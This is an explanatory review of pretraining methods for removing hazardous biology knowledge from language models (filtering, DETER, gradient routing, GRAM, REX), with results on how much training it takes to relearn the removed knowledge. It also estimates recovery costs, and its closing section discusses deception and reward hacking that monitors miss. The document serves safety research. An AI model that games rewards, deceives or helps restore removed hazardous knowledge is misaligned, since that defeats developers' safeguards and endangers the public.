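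Token filtering reduced the model's ability in biology less than document filtering did, for the same reduction in medicine. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

Rathi and Radford then trained the models on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At the largest model size, this took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning with RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. In this experiment, document filtering was therefore only modestly more durable than unlearning, and most of the gain came from filtering individual tokens.

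After the same refusal training, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford suggest that it could recognize medical questions without knowing medicine because it only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The model trained with document filtering learned this distinction poorly and refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

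### Training against a subject

Filtering limits a model's medical knowledge only by removing examples. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also trained the model to predict medical text badly. It removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of all tokens, from the ordinary training data and used the most medical quarter of that text as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it applied one step of gradient ascent on these examples.

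Gradient ascent badly damaged the MATH score when Lizzo and Heck used it to remove arithmetic from a finished model. It did much less harm during pretraining, possibly because the ordinary training steps kept restoring useful abilities. The ascent steps and ordinary steps also kept separate running averages of past gradients, which training uses to smooth its updates, and this reduced the harm. In the smallest model, loss on biology papers (the average error in predicting the next token) rose by 0.57 with separate averages and by 25.6 with shared ones. Resistance to relearning was about the same either way.

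The table gives results for models with 1.03 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model could. The last column compares each model's loss on correct answers to biology questions with the unfiltered model's.

| Method | Tokens to relearn | Relative to document filtering | Increase in biology loss |
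|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million | 2.2 | 1.01 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 20.4 | 0.59 |

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to a factor of 20 in the largest, and it moderately reduced performance on biology. RMU looks better in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments than in Rathi and Radford's comparison, where the effect of token removal lasted 13 times as long. One likely reason is that Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had not been trained on most medical texts.

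Two million tokens are only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and 0.1 million tokens are perhaps 20 papers, far too few to teach medicine. The models had learned from web pages, so the first few papers probably taught them mainly how papers are written, which would lower the loss without restoring much medical knowledge. On medical questions, DETER stayed ahead of document filtering throughout the longer attacks, but token filtering had caught up with DETER by the end. The 20-fold figure therefore describes how fast a model learns to predict medical papers, and the gain in resistance to relearning medicine itself could be considerably smaller.

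### Reserving part of the model

A developer who lets the model read hazardous texts can try to control where the knowledge goes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed selective gradient masking for this purpose. It is a form of gradient routing, which uses the label of each training text to decide which weights the text may change. The procedure is:

1. Reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer before training starts. In the main experiment these were one head out of 32 and 64 neurons out of 4,096.
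2. On text labelled hazardous, run the whole model and calculate all the gradients, then set the gradients to zero for every weight outside the reserved part. Only the reserved weights change.
3. On text confidently labelled harmless, set the reserved weights to zero while the model runs, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. On all other text, train the whole model normally.
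5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero for good.

Step 4 is a risk, because some of the other text will contain hazardous material that the labels missed. In practice most of what the model learns from such text also ends up in the reserved part, an effect called absorption. A small invented example shows why. Suppose the model's prediction for a virology text is

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂

where a₁ is the response of an ordinary neuron to the text, a₂ is the response of a reserved one, and w₁ and w₂ are their output weights. If the prediction is off by e, a training step changes each weight in proportion to e·aᵢ, which changes the prediction in proportion to e·aᵢ². The labelled texts have already taught the reserved neuron to respond strongly to virology, so let a₂ = 3 and a₁ = 1. The reserved neuron then takes up 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the correction, and deleting it removes that share. The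 error e is also small to begin with, because the reserved part already predicts such texts well.

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, from which they tried to remove the Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the network meant to hold Spanish, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage into the rest of the network was equivalent to less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Larger models leaked less, although the largest had only 64 million parameters. Hazardous virology will probably leak more, because it shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary biology, whereas Spanish and English share few words.

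#### Comparison with weak and strict filters

In a more realistic test, a model with 254 million parameters was trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. A weak filter dropped articles classified as biology. A strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science, which contain a good deal of biology. Selective gradient masking left the model with less knowledge of biology than either filter did. It preserved more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but less than the weak one.

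The model was slightly worse on general knowledge than one trained without filtering. An ordinary model could match its score with 5% less compute. Both filters slightly improved general knowledge because the same compute went to fewer subjects.

Relearning biology to the level of the unfiltered model took these amounts of biology text:

| Method | Tokens to relearn |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
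| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The last result may be partly because the model was somewhat worse at everything. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss, and the two relearned biology at about the same pace in the later stages. Selective gradient masking therefore seems about as durable as a good filter. Its advantages are that it tolerates missing labels and lets the developer keep a second copy of the model with the reserved part intact.

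*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects. Its method, GRAM, adds a small separate MLP to each layer for each subject. One model with 800 million parameters had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which a developer could switch on or off in any combination. Switching a module off removed its subject about as well as filtering did, and the model resisted relearning about as well, at least over half a million tokens of further training. The shared weights also learned from half of the batches on these subjects. Removal probably worked anyway because the subject's module was active during those batches and absorbed most of each correction.

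### Moving knowledge into removable experts

These methods require training a new model from the start. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted gradient masking to models that already exist. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Two of the three models they tested have 256 experts per layer and use eight at a time. The steps are:

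1. In each layer, find the eight experts that the router uses more often for hazardous text than for general text, by the widest margin. Add copies of them to the layer and weaken the originals.
2. Continue training. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, and general text changes only the old ones. General text also has to manage without the new experts, so the old ones get no practice on hazardous material and gradually lose it. Two extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and general tokens elsewhere.
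3. Delete the new experts, and apply a light round of RMU to what is left.
4. Put the new experts back, give the model its usual training on instructions, and delete them again before release.

The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after the training on instructions, which used 250 million tokens and excluded the life sciences:

| Model | Original model | REX | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
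| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% → 42.8% | 44.1% → 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 37.4% → 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% → 41.3% | 29.2% → 60.8% |

On Qwen3.5, restoring the new experts at the end of step 3 raised accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, which is strong evidence that they hold most of the knowledge. The separation was less complete on Intern-S2, where deletion alone lowered accuracy only from 79.4% to 64.3% and the round of RMU caused the rest of the drop. Intern-S2 also had the largest rebound, as one would expect if more of its remaining knowledge was hidden rather than removed.

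The comparison of rebounds also favours REX because the router could send biology-related tokens to the new experts during instruction tuning, and the developer then deleted whatever those experts had learned. The models treated with RMU had no such experts. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have them either, so any further training changes the weights that remain. The results show that a developer can keep training a model without bringing the knowledge back, but they don't show how well the released model would resist an outsider's attempts to restore it.

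### What the methods cost

Filters depend heavily on good labels. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the filter from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of what it removes is hazardous. In Rathi and Radford's tests, even a small increase in labelling errors made token filtering much weaker. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some other knowledge it should have. With DETER, when a harmless document is mislabelled, the model loses it as a positive example and may also train against it. Gradient routing suffers less from missing labels, and GRAM removed far more than filtering did when only part of the data had labels.

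Every method loses some neighbouring knowledge. REX lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%, while RMU left it unchanged. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of the test but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in each of the three models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a more basic limit, which is that some hazardous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

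Filtering adds little compute if a developer wants one model. It requires much more if approved researchers need versions with different knowledge, because each version must be pretrained separately. GRAM produced the equivalent of five filtered models with the compute needed for one. REX needs only additional training of an existing model, which is probably its greatest practical advantage.

Most of the evidence comes from small models. The largest models tested had 254 million parameters for selective gradient masking, about 1 billion for DETER, 1.8 billion for token filtering, 5 billion for GRAM and 6.9 billion for *Deep Ignorance*. REX is the exception, with models of up to 35 billion. Much of this work measures how well a model predicts text on a subject, which is only a rough guide to whether the model could help someone do something dangerous. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production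 models and is not sure it ever will.

### Durability in larger models

Maiwald and colleagues tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size, using models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering hurt predictions about viral proteins more in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. It hardly changed predictions about other proteins. For example, scaling up raised the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in the filtered ones.

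Recovery also took more compute in the larger model. Training on the missing proteins until the model matched an unfiltered one took 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs (10¹⁸ operations) at 650 million parameters and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Even at 3 billion, this cost less than $80. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, recovery in a model 100 times larger would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which many groups could afford.

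The studies seem to disagree about how scale affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less further training relative to their pretraining, whereas Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Much of the disagreement may come from how they trained the models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, as developers usually do, while all the protein models were trained on the same amount of data. In Glarou and Jaggi's results, too, recovery took more compute in absolute terms as models grew. Their largest filtered model needed slightly fewer tokens to relearn than the smallest, but each token required about nine times as much compute, so the total rose roughly sevenfold.

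A lack of data may protect a filtered model better than the cost of computing does. Filtering out some families of viruses had little effect on predictions about others, so a model evidently needs examples from a family to make good predictions about it. But anyone can download most virus sequences, so filtering makes more sense for knowledge that is hard to collect, or together with controls on who can obtain the data.

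The trend could also reverse. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

### Why traits are harder

Filtering pretraining data has been much less effective at changing how a model behaves than at limiting what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies from 2025 in which developers removed toxic or harmful text from the pretraining data. After safety training, the models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than those trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from one of these studies and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to further training.

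Their explanation is that facts about a pathogen are precise and come from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity requires no precise knowledge. Deception is an even clearer example of such a tendency. Novels, histories, court reports and poker advice describe it, and a model needs much of this material to recognize a lie or warn a user about fraud. A model can also learn to deceive without imitating any text, as when reinforcement learning rewards a program that only appears to work. Filtering could still remove particular knowledge that a deceptive model would use, such as descriptions of the tests that developers run. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to such cases but have not tested this.

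Gradient routing can sort a model's own behaviour during later training, so it doesn't strictly need separate texts. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a version for reinforcement learning, tested on models of up to 8 billion parameters. A monitor labels unwanted behaviour, and training directs what the model learns from it into a removable adapter. The monitors systematically missed some unwanted behaviour, so the method has to rely partly on absorption.

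Absorption has the same problem with deception as detection does. It works when unlabelled examples activate the same reserved weights as labelled ones, but different kinds of deception seem to share only a weak signal, so an unfamiliar kind of lie may not activate those weights. The model would then learn it in the weights that the developer keeps.
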